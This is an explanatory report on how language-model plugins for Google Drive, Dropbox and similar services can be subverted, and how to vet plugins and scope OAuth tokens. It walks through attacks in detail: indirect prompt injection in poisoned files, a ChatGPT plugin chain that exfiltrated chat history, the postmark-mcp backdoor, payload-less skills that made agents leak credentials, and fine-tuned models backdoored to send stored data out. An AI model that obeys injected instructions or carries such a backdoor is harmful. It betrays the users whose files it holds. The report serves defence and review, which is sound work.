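# Cloud-storage plugins for language models: how they are used to steal files or plant harmful ones, and how to prevent it

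## How a language model reads and writes cloud files, and where the connection can be subverted

Cloud-storage services such as Google Drive, OneDrive, SharePoint and Dropbox keep files on remote servers and let other software work with them on a user's behalf, now including language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs an add-on called a plugin to find a contract in someone's Dropbox. The plugin sends the model's requests to the outside service and returns the results. Vendors also call similar add-ons connectors, apps, extensions or MCP servers.

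A plugin gives the model a fixed set of actions, called tools. A Dropbox help page updated in March 2026 lists eight tools for the company's official plugin, which was then in beta. They include searching by name or content, extracting text from files up to 5 MB, creating a text file, and creating a shared link with invitations for up to 25 people. Anthropic's *Dropbox* page lists nineteen tools for the Dropbox plugin for Claude, including move, copy and delete. A model that chooses and runs several tools in a row to finish a task is called an agent.

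These plugins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how plugins describe their tools to a model and receive its calls. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the standard in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The latest version is dated 28 July 2026. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a chapter of the specification, describes three parts. The host is the application the user talks to; it coordinates the model, keeps the conversation and enforces consent. A client inside the host manages the connection to exactly one server. The server is the plugin's side of the connection and carries out the calls. Google runs both the server and the storage for Drive, but a company can also run a server that connects to an unrelated company's storage.

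### One request from start to finish

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to summarise the supplier contract and save the summary. The manager had already connected the storage account by signing in through a browser window the assistant opened and approving a list of permissions, called scopes, such as reading all files or only selected ones. An authorization server then issued an OAuth token, a credential that lets the plugin act on the account within those scopes without the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules require the client to send the token with every web request to the server, and the server to check that the token was meant for it and not for another service.

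A third party's server needs a second credential. The software vendor Zuplo's glossary of the protocol says that a server may not pass the client's token on to another service. So an outside company whose plugin connects to Dropbox or Drive has to keep its own token for the storage account on its own machines. Anyone auditing such a plugin should know where that second token is stored, because it gives access to the files.

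Next the client requests a list of the server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs. The host places this list in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The context also holds the application's standing instructions, the manager's request and, later, whatever the tools return.

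The model now writes a structured call that names the search tool and gives "supplier contract" as the search term. The host passes the call to the client, which sends it to the server with the token. The server validates the token, the storage service checks which files the account may open, and the server returns a list of matches. The model picks the most likely match and writes a second call to read that file. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* uses the same two calls, a search and then a read, to test a new connection.

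The contract's text then enters the model's context, next to the manager's request. The model writes its summary and makes a third call, which creates a new file in the manager's storage.

A person may not see these actions before they happen. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Google goes further and has its server request approval for sensitive actions. Its examples include sharing files, trashing files and accessing shared data, but not creating files.

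### What the storage service can and cannot check

All three calls passed the storage service's normal checks that the token was valid, the scope covered the action, and the account had permission to open the file. Google says its Drive server inherits the user's permissions and data governance controls, and Anthropic limits Claude to Dropbox files that the user can already access. These controls stop an agent from opening a colleague's private folder just because someone asked it to.

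The storage service receives a tool name and some arguments, with a valid credential attached, but not the reason for the call. A request to read the payroll folder looks the same whether the manager asked for it or a sentence in the supplier's contract prompted it. This is partly a deliberate privacy choice. Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, and each request now travels on its own, with its own version number and client details (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

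Google requires anyone who connects an application to its Drive server on a user's behalf to register the application as an AI-powered agent, and it gives administrators agent attribution and audit logging. An investigator can therefore separate an agent's actions from those the user took by hand, but cannot tell from the log whose instruction the agent was following.

### Instructions and data in one stream

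Now suppose the supplier's contract ends with an instruction, in small print, that any summary of it should rhyme. A human assistant would ignore this, but a model may well write a rhyming summary, even though the manager didn't ask for one. This is indirect prompt injection, where a model reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. A document that contains such instructions is called a poisoned file. The Record gives a less innocent example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV so that a screening system approves it for interview.

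This happens because a model reads its whole context as one sequence of short fragments, called tokens (unrelated to OAuth tokens). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the user's trusted instructions and the text of outside documents pass through the same network layers, with no hard boundary in the architecture to separate them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

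The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterized queries reliably prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before any user input arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

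Developers can mark off outside text with delimiters, label it as untrusted or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in a standard model, which maps instructions and data into the same mathematical space, unless something else enforces a separation between them. The proof covers only this class of architecture and does not estimate how often attacks succeed.

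Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, even though their internal state contains information about the difference. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, and found that they could identify whether a piece of text was serving as instruction or data, even when its content and format changed. The agents could still follow commands embedded in the data, so this information does not dependably govern what a model does next. Adjusting the internal state directly made attacks succeed less often, but adjustments learned on one kind of input worked poorly on others.

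A file can also contain an injection that has no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, which requires the model to follow the injected instruction instead of the user's task. This distinction matters to anyone buying a scanner, because detecting suspicious wording does not prove that the wording would have controlled the model.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for the outsider's benefit. A storage agent fits this description closely because it holds a valid token for the manager's files and reads text from people who have no such token.

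### Three ways to subvert the connection

The plugin itself may be malicious. Whoever runs its server receives every call the model sends there and writes every result, so the operator can copy files as they pass through or make a tool behave differently from its description. A plugin can also become malicious after approval if its owner changes it, sells it or loses control of it to an intruder. Under the protocol, a server's list of tools can change over time, and clients are supposed to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they come from a trusted server.

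An attacker can also steal an honest plugin's token and use it to call the storage service directly, bypassing the model. Injection filters and confirmation prompts in the chat window can't stop this. The damage depends on the token's scope, how long it lasts, and how quickly someone revokes it.

An attacker can also steer a legitimate plugin with injected text. The plugin works as its maker intended, no one steals the token, and the user has approved the connection. The attacker only has to get the model to read a file, an email or a web page that contains the text. This can be very easy with cloud storage, since receiving documents from outsiders is one of its main uses.

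Real attacks can combine these. A malicious weather plugin has no token for the user's Drive, but it can put instructions in its tool descriptions or results to try to make the assistant misuse the legitimate Drive plugin that is also connected. The distinction still matters to the owner of the files because the remedies differ. Vetting a plugin's developer doesn't protect against a supplier's contract that contains injected instructions, and an attacker with a stolen token can reach the files even if the model refuses every injection.

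### Files taken out, harmful files put in

An attacker who subverts the connection can steal confidential files or plant harmful ones. Stolen files can leave through any outbound route, such as a web request, a message, or a shared link. A planted file might be a false invoice, altered payment instructions, a malicious program with a familiar name, or another poisoned file left for the next agent to read.

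The word "upload" can describe either theft or planting, so incident reports that use it loosely can mislead. An agent can upload the victim's files to an account the attacker controls, which is theft, or upload the attacker's material into the victim's own storage, which is planting. Theft leaves traces at the outbound routes, and planting leaves them in the record of new and changed files, so an investigator who checks only one may miss the other.

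A Dropbox file request is a standing invitation for other people to upload files into the user's Dropbox. Anthropic suggests using it to collect vendor invoices. If an agent creates a file request and its address reaches the wrong person, that person can put files into the account without a token for it.

| How the connection is subverted | Files taken out | Harmful files put in |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered storage plugin | Yes, since file contents pass through the operator's server | Yes, if its access to the storage includes writing |
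| Stolen token of an honest plugin | Yes, if the scope includes reading | Yes, if the scope includes writing |
| Honest plugin steered by injected text | Yes, if the agent can read the files and has an outbound route | Yes, if the agent has a tool that creates or changes files |

In the bottom row, planting a file requires fewer capabilities than stealing one. To steal a file through injected text, an attacker needs a tool that reads files and a way to get the contents out. Planting one takes only a tool that writes, which the manager's request for a saved summary already requires. Overwriting and deleting files also need no outbound route. Google warns users of its Drive server that hidden instructions could let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data".

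### From ChatGPT plugins to apps

Researchers described much of this soon after OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Each plugin had a manifest, with one description for the user and another for the model, and a specification of the calls it accepted. Its code ran on the developer's own servers. That summer, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) systematically worked out in *LLM Platform Security* how plugins, users and the platform could each attack the others. They then read the manifests of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and tried out suspicious ones in ChatGPT to see which of those attacks were plausible in practice.

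Iqbal and colleagues counted 27 plugins that could hijack a user's account on another service and 35 that could harvest user data. Six could take over the model's session. One of these, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, had an instruction in its own description to always reply in English. ChatGPT followed it for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never called the plugin. The effect was harmless, but a description loaded from outside had changed the assistant's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The researchers also found two plugins listed twice, with identical code under different developers, and could not establish whether the copies were malicious.

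The counts cover what plugins were capable of doing. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks, and they acknowledged that many of the risks could come from bugs or poor practice. When they disclosed the findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, but the researchers disagreed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, then built a working attack. In their test, the user had two ordinary plugins switched on, one that read web pages and one that created online documents. The user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to open a page that the attacker had prepared. Text on that page made the model call the document plugin, which copied the user's chat history into a document. The chat window then sent the document's link to the attacker by automatically loading an image address that contained it. The attacker did not access the user's account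 or type anything into the chat. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with eight popular web-reading plugins, and the attack worked with all of them.

Neither plugin was malicious, and no one stole a token. The web plugin supplied the hostile text, and the document plugin copied the conversation. A reviewer who looked at either plugin alone could reasonably have approved it. The same attack on an assistant with a storage plugin could copy much more, such as a folder of contracts.

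OpenAI had two safeguards, a check on outgoing links and the model's tendency to ask for confirmation before following an instruction from a web page. Both failed. The second failed because the model accepted a confirmation that came from the page itself. An approval step in the chat is reliable only to the extent that it can establish who is approving. This is one argument for approval forms like those Google now uses, which the server sends to the application for the user to answer.

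Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to OpenAI but did not record a fix in their paper. The product they attacked no longer exists in that form, because OpenAI turned plugins into Actions, which had a similar structure and were part of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT users now connect outside services as apps. According to Dropbox's instructions, a user connects Dropbox by creating an app, entering the address of Dropbox's MCP server and choosing OAuth for sign-in.

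Before the move to MCP, Iqbal and colleagues objected that running all plugins in one conversation exposed a user's dealings with one plugin to another. MCP's design principles address this by keeping the conversation in the host and isolating the servers from one another. But the host still gives every server's results to a single model, so text from one plugin can influence a call to another, which is the route Wu and colleagues used.

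### The lethal trifecta

Their attack was possible because the agent had access to private data, took in untrusted content, and could send data to the outside world. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and argues that an attacker can easily trick any agent with all three into handing over the data. In Wu and colleagues' attack, the private data was the chat history, the untrusted content was the web page, and the way out was the image address.

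A cloud-storage plugin can supply all three by itself. The files are private, and some of them came from suppliers, customers and strangers. A tool that creates shared links, or invites people to a folder by email, can expose files to outsiders even if the agent has no web access. Willison gives GitHub's official plugin as a precedent. It could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code repositories, and publish material where outsiders could see it.

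The idea helps someone approving a connection ask specific questions about a set of tools and see what to remove. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. Those fixes protect a product as shipped, but a user who adds a second plugin may open a new route that the vendor never considered, and MCP makes adding plugins easy. Willison has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through.

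But the trifecta describes only theft, so an auditor who relies on it alone will miss attacks that plant harmful files. An agent that cannot send data out can still read a poisoned contract and save a summary with the wrong bank details. The manager will find that summary in the usual folder, under the expected name.

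## Checking a plugin before approval and after every change

A company should review any plugin that can open cloud storage before anyone connects an account, because the plugin is software from an outside supplier. The reviewer needs to find out who publishes and hosts the plugin, which tools it offers, what the model will read in its descriptions, where it sends data, and how updates arrive. Updates are easy to overlook, but an update may give a read-only plugin the ability to delete files.

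### How a malicious plugin works within the protocol

The operator of a malicious storage plugin can collect files without exploiting a software flaw, even if every call and result is valid under the Model Context Protocol.

One way a plugin can collect private data is to request more input than a tool needs. A file search needs only a search term. If the tool's schema also has a field for background on the user's task, the model may put part of a confidential contract there, and the plugin's operator receives it.

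The plugin can also return text that steers the model. For example, a search tool might return a real list of files followed by an instruction to open the payroll folder. This is an indirect prompt injection that comes from the plugin itself rather than from a supplier's document.

The operator can also copy files as they pass through its server. The user and the model receive a normal result, and the storage service records one ordinary read.

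Anthropic's directory policy forbids plugins from collecting more of the user's context than they need and from containing hidden instructions. A reviewer can check the schema for unnecessary inputs and may find hidden instructions by testing the tools. It is much harder to find out whether the operator's server copies the user's data, because an outsider cannot inspect the code that runs there.

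### The postmark-mcp package

The best-documented plugin that turned malicious in an update, postmark-mcp, handled email rather than files. It let an assistant send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, and users downloaded it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that the first fifteen versions had worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the plugin's developer a blind copy of every email.

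Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the package's first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions covered about two days. Koi, however, describes a trusted tool that had become part of developers' daily work. A long list of releases can look like a track record, so a reviewer should check the dates as well as the number.

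The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but it based this on a guess that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total.

Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package, that it had never published its own MCP server on npm, and that the incident did not affect its service. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but Snyk warned that copies already on people's computers keep running until someone uninstalls them, and that users also need to replace any passwords or keys they sent by email in that period.

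Snyk found only one notable difference between the last clean version and version 1.0.18, in the code that sends the message. The tool and inputs presented to the model stayed the same, as did the confirmation shown to the user. A similar update could make a storage plugin copy each file it opens, and a reviewer who compared only the tool descriptions before and after the update would find no change.

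### Who publishes and hosts the plugin

The reviewer should reach the plugin through the link in the storage company's own documentation. Postmark similarly tells its customers to avoid any package that claims to be official but does not appear in its documentation. Impersonation has continued since then. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package with a name similar to that of the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database. Installing the package automatically ran a script that sent out details including the computer's name.

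A plugin that uses Dropbox's name fails this check if Dropbox's site doesn't link to it. A plugin also fails if its page tells the user to install a separate helper program first, a trick the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls a fake prerequisite. But a plausible publisher doesn't prove that a plugin is safe. According to Koi, the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

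OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* require every publisher to verify an individual or business identity before its plugin can appear in the directory. Anthropic's directory requires a server's domain to match the service it offers, but does not require technical proof of domain ownership. These checks help establish who is responsible for a plugin, which is useful after an incident, but they do not show that its code is safe.

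The reviewer also needs to know where the plugin runs. A local package runs on the user's computer and may be able to reach other files and credentials there. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and if the operator is not the storage company, it also holds its own token for the storage account. This can be reasonable, but the reviewer should reject the plugin if nobody can identify the operator.

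### Which tools can write or delete

The next step is to list every tool in the plugin and check whether the assistant's job requires it. An assistant that summarises contracts needs to search and read files, and perhaps create one for the summary, but not delete files or change who can open them. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* notes that SharePoint plugins can create sharing links, invite recipients and manage permissions.

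A tool that can send any request to the storage service is a bad sign, because someone who allows it to read files also allows it to delete them. Anthropic rejects such tools from its directory and requires developers to put read and write operations in separate tools.

Both companies also require developers to label tools as read-only or destructive. OpenAI's definition of destructive includes overwriting a file, revoking access and sending a message that the user cannot take back, even if the tool does so only in certain modes. Claude can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a delete tool labeled read-only might run without it. Because developers supply the labels, a reviewer should check them by trying each tool in a test account that contains no real files.

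A read-only tool can still disclose information. PromptArmor points out that a search sends the query to whoever runs the service, and the query may contain confidential text. This matters less when Google searches a Drive it already hosts than when an unrelated company's server receives the query.

### What the descriptions tell the model

Tool descriptions enter the model's context, so the reviewer should read their full text, not just the summary in the directory. A good description of a file-search tool says what the tool searches and when to use it. Under its submission criteria, Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell Claude to use tools the user did not request, interfere with other tools, fetch instructions from an outside source, or contain hidden or encoded text.

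Some plugins also supply general instructions that apply to more than one tool. ChatGPT introduced a field for these in 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* found no plugins using the field in early May and 283 by the end of June. Most used it to help the model operate the plugin properly, but one plugin, Aleph, used it to instruct the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong, misleading or incomplete. PromptArmor observed that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work, though it did not report any leaks. A reviewer should ask what such a tool sends and who reads it.

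### Where the data is processed

File contents may pass through more companies than the user expects, because a plugin may use a second AI service. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 plugins then in Claude's directory, which had 7,517 tools between them, and judged how likely each tool was to use such a service. It flagged 386 tools in 189 plugins, or 39 per cent of the directory. These flags are judgements about likely behaviour, not measurements of network traffic.

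PromptArmor flagged five of the twenty tools in the plugin from Box, a cloud-storage company, including those that use Box's own AI to answer questions about documents. A user who thinks only Claude is reading a contract may also be sending it to another model. That model might run in a country that the customer's contracts do not allow, and its provider might keep the text or train on it. The vendor can also replace the model without telling the customer.

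The reviewer should ask the vendor which companies process file contents, in which countries, and how long each company keeps them. An answer that covers only the vendor's own servers is incomplete. An organization that objects to an outside company processing its files may still be able to use the rest of the plugin, since Claude lets administrators block individual tools.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also logs what Claude sends to a tool and what the tool returns, and it stores the credentials for remote plugins in its own vault. Extensions that run on the user's computer store their credentials on that computer.

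### How updates arrive

A plugin installed as a local package gets new code when the user's software installs a new version, but the operator of a remote server can change the code at any time, and the next call uses it. The reviewer should find out which kind the plugin is, who is notified of changes, and whether new tools become available automatically. If the vendor always runs the latest version and doesn't announce changes, the approval applies only to the code running on the day of the review.

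PromptArmor's change study shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. The firm tracked 2,517 plugins already available in ChatGPT and Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In that time, 931 of them, or 37 per cent, changed. They gained 1,686 tools, and developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs of 664 tools. Twenty-one plugins that had been read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content.

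Two of the large storage plugins changed a good deal:

| Plugin and type of tool | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, all tools | 8 | 24 |
| Dropbox, tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Dropbox, tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Google Drive, all tools | 35 | 47 |
| Google Drive, tools marked destructive | 9 | 16 |

Google Drive's new tools could delete, share, upload and overwrite files. Someone who approved the Dropbox plugin in early May because it could not delete anything would have needed to reconsider that approval by July.

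PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, so it benefits if they seem alarming. The figure in its title, one change every nine minutes, covers every kind of change across the whole group and is a poor guide to any single plugin. Most of the changes look like ordinary product development, and the firm did not identify any of them as an attack. The 21 plugins that stopped being read-only were less than 1 per cent of the total.

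Some of the counts may also reflect how plugins declare their abilities. For example, PromptArmor records Dropbox's permission scopes rising from zero to eight, but the plugin could already write to users' accounts, so it must have had some permission before. The counts of tools are easier to interpret. Even if a developer adds a delete tool for a good reason, it is dangerous if a poisoned file can cause the model to use it, so the reviewer needs to know about it.

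### Skills and downloaded models

A company that carefully vets its storage plugin may still load an unvetted skill into the same agent. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill with no code could make an agent steal data. They wrote the harmful instructions in plain language as routine rules and tried them on three coding agents and three models with 600 tasks.

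In the most vulnerable combination, the agent leaked confidential data in 77.67 per cent of tests. Average rates of complete leakage ranged from 36 to 62 per cent. The agents wrote the harmful code themselves while carrying out what looked like a normal request. Two scanners caught up to 99.81 per cent of older attacks that contained recognisable code or commands, but flagged none of the new files. After the researchers refined the files automatically, the scanners still caught no more than a third of them.

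Liu and colleagues assumed that the user had already installed the skill, and their agents could run commands on the computer. Their attacks targeted credentials, not cloud files. The success rates therefore don't apply to a storage assistant that cannot run code. The scanners' failure applies more widely, because a harmful instruction in ordinary prose contains no suspicious code for them to detect. Someone has to read the skill and ask why, for example, instructions for formatting a report require the agent to send anything to an outside address.

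Attackers have already placed malicious skills in the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw and stolen cloud credentials from people who installed them, in a campaign called ClawHavoc that Liu and colleagues cite.

A company that runs its own model has to vet the model too. Many organisations download open models that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular field. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, showed that such a model can contain a backdoor. Their models behaved normally until a question included certain everyday terms from the model's field. The model then used one tool to read the user's stored information and another to send it out, disguised as an ordinary search request.

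The stored information in these experiments was the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. A model with a storage plugin could presumably be trained to take files in the same way. The attack applies to people who download and run models themselves. Zhang and Pei say that centrally hosted services with strict allowlists, which permit only listed connections, are less exposed. Ordinary test questions may not reveal the backdoor in a downloaded model because they may not contain the terms that trigger it. The reviewer should find out who fine-tuned the model and on what data, and choose another model if either is unclear.

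### What a directory listing guarantees

A listing in an official directory is useful but limited evidence about a plugin. Anthropic labels third-party plugins in its directory either Community or Verified. It screens Community plugins before listing them but does not review them in depth. For Verified plugins, reviewers also test that each tool works. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Once a user connects a Community plugin, its tools have the same access as those of any other plugin with the same permissions. Custom plugins, which users add by web address, get no review.

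The policy provides for initial and ongoing reviews, but under the directory terms Anthropic "is not obligated to monitor" listed software. Even Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), the listing for a plugin that scans for malicious skills, carries the standard warning that Anthropic cannot verify that the tools won't change.

Anthropic lets the developer of a remote server add or change tools without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude picked up new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic does scan each new version of a downloadable package, and it keeps offering the last published version until the new one passes.

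OpenAI used to lock a plugin's tool names and descriptions after publication, according to a developer's post on its forum, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. OpenAI has since replaced that rule with periodic automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they pass, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. Moving a plugin to a different host requires a new submission. These rules give ChatGPT users some protection against the kinds of change that PromptArmor counted.

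OpenAI stores only the definition of each tool, while calls go to the developer's live server. The developer can therefore change the code behind an approved tool without a new review, as long as its declared inputs and outputs stay the same. A remote version of the postmark-mcp backdoor could have been added this way.

### Pinned versions and renewed consent

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and keeping it until someone chooses another. A team that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the backdoor. A developer who then compared the old and new code before upgrading could have seen the added line.

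Pinning a plugin to one version delays security fixes, and a team that had pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept the backdoor even after the package disappeared from npm. Someone still has to review each upgrade and watch for warnings about the version in use.

A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, which helps against an intruder who replaces the package. It would not have helped users of postmark-mcp, because the publisher added the harmful line of code himself.

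Neither measure can prevent changes to the code on a remote server, since the user never receives a copy. The client can save the tool definitions at approval and block the plugin if they change. This would catch a new delete tool or an extra input, but not an operator who starts copying files without changing the definitions.

Requiring renewed consent gives a person the chance to review such changes. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can enable all new actions automatically, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Disabling new actions is the safest choice for a storage plugin, because enabling only read actions depends on correct labels, and even a correctly labelled read tool can expose more files to the model. Disabling new actions does not turn off those already enabled, and some apps don't offer the setting.

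Default settings for new tools vary by subscription. When OpenAI moved its tools for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, it turned them on for Business customers but left them off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enabled them. A small company on the Business plan may therefore have new tools that can edit its files without anyone there having decided to allow them. In Claude, administrators can choose whether a plugin's write and delete tools are always allowed, need approval or are blocked.

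Renewed consent also takes time. At the average rates in PromptArmor's study, a company with twenty plugins would see about thirteen new tools and nine rewritten descriptions every six weeks. An administrator can manage that many by reviewing them together, but an employee prompted for each one in the middle of other work may approve them without reading. It makes sense to prioritize new inputs, any change of host, and new tools that write, delete or share.

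## Granting access and protecting the tokens

A plugin that passes review still needs permission to open someone's files, which it gets through an OAuth grant. The damage a thief could do with a stolen token depends largely on choices the developer, the user and the administrator made when setting up the connection.

### How a grant works

Suppose the office manager connects an assistant to Google Drive. The assistant opens a browser window on Google's site, with a request that names the application and the scopes it wants. The manager signs in there, so the password goes only to Google, and Google then shows a consent screen that lists those scopes.

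If the manager agrees, Google sends the browser back to the application with an authorization code, a short string that works only once. The application sends this code directly to Google's authorization server, which returns an access token, the credential the application uses to request files. This step keeps the token out of the browser's address bar and history, where other software might find it.

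Access tokens expire quickly, so Google can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens so that the manager doesn't have to sign in again every hour. A refresh token is therefore more useful to a thief than an access token.

| Item | Who keeps it | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Record of consent | The storage provider | Until the user or an administrator withdraws it |
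| Authorization code | The browser carries it to the application, which uses it at once | Ten minutes at most, as the OAuth standard recommends |
| Access token | The application | About an hour at Google, 60 to 90 minutes at Microsoft, four hours at Dropbox |
| Refresh token | The application | At Google, until someone revokes it or six months pass without use; at Microsoft, 90 days, renewed with use; at Dropbox, until someone revokes it |

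Agarwal's *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026) explains that an application of this kind stores both tokens on its own servers. The user therefore depends on the security of a company whose systems they cannot see. Changing the password may not help, because OAuth access does not use it. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that organisations rarely check these grants after first approving them.

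### Choosing how much a token can reach

Google, Microsoft and Dropbox offer both narrow and broad permissions. In Microsoft Graph, which applications use to reach OneDrive and SharePoint, a permission can cover what one user can access or the whole tenant, meaning all of an organisation's Microsoft 365 data.

| Permission | What a stolen token could read or change | What the application cannot do |
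|---|---|---|
| Google Drive, full (`drive`) | Read every file the user can open; edit, share or delete wherever the user has the right to | No loss of function |
| Google Drive, read-only (`drive.readonly`) | Read every file the user can open, but change none | Save a summary, edit or share |
| Google Drive, per-file (`drive.file`) | Read, edit, share or delete files that the application created or the user selected for it | Search the rest of the Drive |
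| Microsoft Graph, user-wide (`Files.Read.All` or `Files.ReadWrite.All`, delegated) | Read every file the signed-in user can open; the second version can also change files | Work on files that the user cannot open |
| Microsoft Graph, tenant-wide (the same two names, application type) | Read every file in the organisation's OneDrive and SharePoint; the second version can also change them | No loss of function |
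| Microsoft Graph, selected sites (`Sites.Selected`) | Read or change files only in SharePoint sites that an administrator has assigned, according to the role given for each | Reach a new site before an administrator assigns it |
| Dropbox, full access | Read or change files anywhere in the user's Dropbox, depending on the actions approved | No loss of function |
| Dropbox, app folder | Read or change files only in the application's own folder, depending on the actions approved | Find existing files unless the user moves or copies them there |

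Microsoft uses the same names for user-wide and tenant-wide permissions, so a reviewer who sees `Files.Read.All` needs to check whether the permission is delegated or application. A delegated token can reach only the files that one employee can open. An application token works with no user signed in, so the limits on any one employee's account don't apply.

Google's per-file scope covers only a few files but allows writing to them. A thief could use a stolen per-file token to copy and damage those files, whereas a read-only token could expose the whole Drive to copying but not to changes. The per-file scope suits an assistant that summarises chosen contracts, since the user only has to pick the files first. An assistant that has to find a contract when nobody remembers where it is needs broader read access.

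A selected SharePoint site can still hold many thousands of files. Microsoft also offers selected permissions for individual lists, folders and files, but someone has to assign them and keep them up to date.

### A worked example of exposure

In a hypothetical example, an employee can open 120,000 files, but the assistant's task needs only 300 of them. If the assistant has full access, a stolen token exposes all 120,000 files. Per-file access limits the exposure to 300, a 400-fold reduction.

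This treats every file as equally valuable. Suppose one file is a spreadsheet of passwords, and the company judges that losing it would do as much harm as losing 50,000 ordinary files. Full access then exposes 119,999 ordinary files plus the spreadsheet, or 169,999 units of harm. If the spreadsheet is among the 300 selected files, per-file access exposes 50,299 units, a reduction of only about 3.4-fold. If it is not, per-file access exposes 300 units, a reduction of about 567-fold.

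It is therefore worth checking the 300 files for passwords and keys before connecting anything. Even 50,000 may be too low, because a password can open systems unrelated to cloud storage.

The count also leaves out whether a thief could change the files. A thief with the per-file token could alter up to 300 files, while one with a read-only token for all 120,000 could alter none. The count also excludes the vendor's other customers. A thief who stole the tokens of all 500 similar users from one vendor could reach 150,000 files under per-file access and 60 million under full access, counting shared files more than once.

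### Context.ai and Vercel

In 2026 an attacker used a token stolen from the AI company Context.ai to get into Vercel, a cloud platform where developers run websites and applications. Context.ai had launched AI Office Suite in June 2025. Its agents could build documents and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications, including Google Workspace, Google's package of business email, calendar and Drive.

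Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that in March the company found and stopped an intrusion into its servers on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the suite. In April, after Vercel supplied information, Context.ai learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users before the shutdown. Closing the servers would not by itself have cancelled any tokens already copied.

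Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* (Willing, 2026) quotes a revised statement in which Context.ai said the employee had approved every Workspace permission the suite requested. The suite's agents were supposed to use these permissions for tasks such as writing emails and creating documents. Context.ai has since taken down the suite's OAuth application.

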